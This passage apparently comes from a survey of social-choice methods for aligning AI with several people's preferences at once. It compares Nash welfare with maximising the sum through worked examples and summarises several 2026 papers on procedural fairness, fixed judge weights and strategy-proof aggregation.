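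Suppose six people value only statement A and four value only statement B, each at 1. Maximising the sum always selects A, while Nash welfare selects A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the four people's scores run from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, Nash welfare always selects A. The guarantee still holds, because A now gives them 0.5, more than the 0.4 they would get from B if it were chosen 40% of the time. Whether this is fair to them depends on whether A is really worth something to them or the 0.5 only reflects how the model assigns scores.

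*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) applies a similar condition to people's representation in a decision instead of their payoffs, and proves that maximising Nash welfare can violate it. Suppose Alice values X at 1 and Y at 0.9, while Bob values X at 0 and Y at 1. Maximising Nash welfare always selects Y. If representation is measured by how often a person's favourite is chosen, Alice has none, but with an equal share of control she could choose X half of the time. Guarantees about payoffs can thus conflict with guarantees about control.

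Other methods have no explicit fallback. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) considers a model that writes one response for several people, such as a travel plan for a group. If another model judges the responses, the weight it gives each person can vary between evaluations. The paper proposes fixing the weights in advance, based on how much each person would have to sacrifice, as estimated from the request. This makes the weights consistent but does not ensure that everyone would rather join the trip than stay at home. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) focuses on preventing people from gaining by misreporting their preferences, with the random dictator as its main example.

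According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward function for each party and trained one policy under Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. Comparing these objectives shows how the choice of objective affects each party. Measuring the effect of the fallback would require keeping the objective fixed and changing the fallback, for example from the original model's performance to that of a model trained for each party alone.
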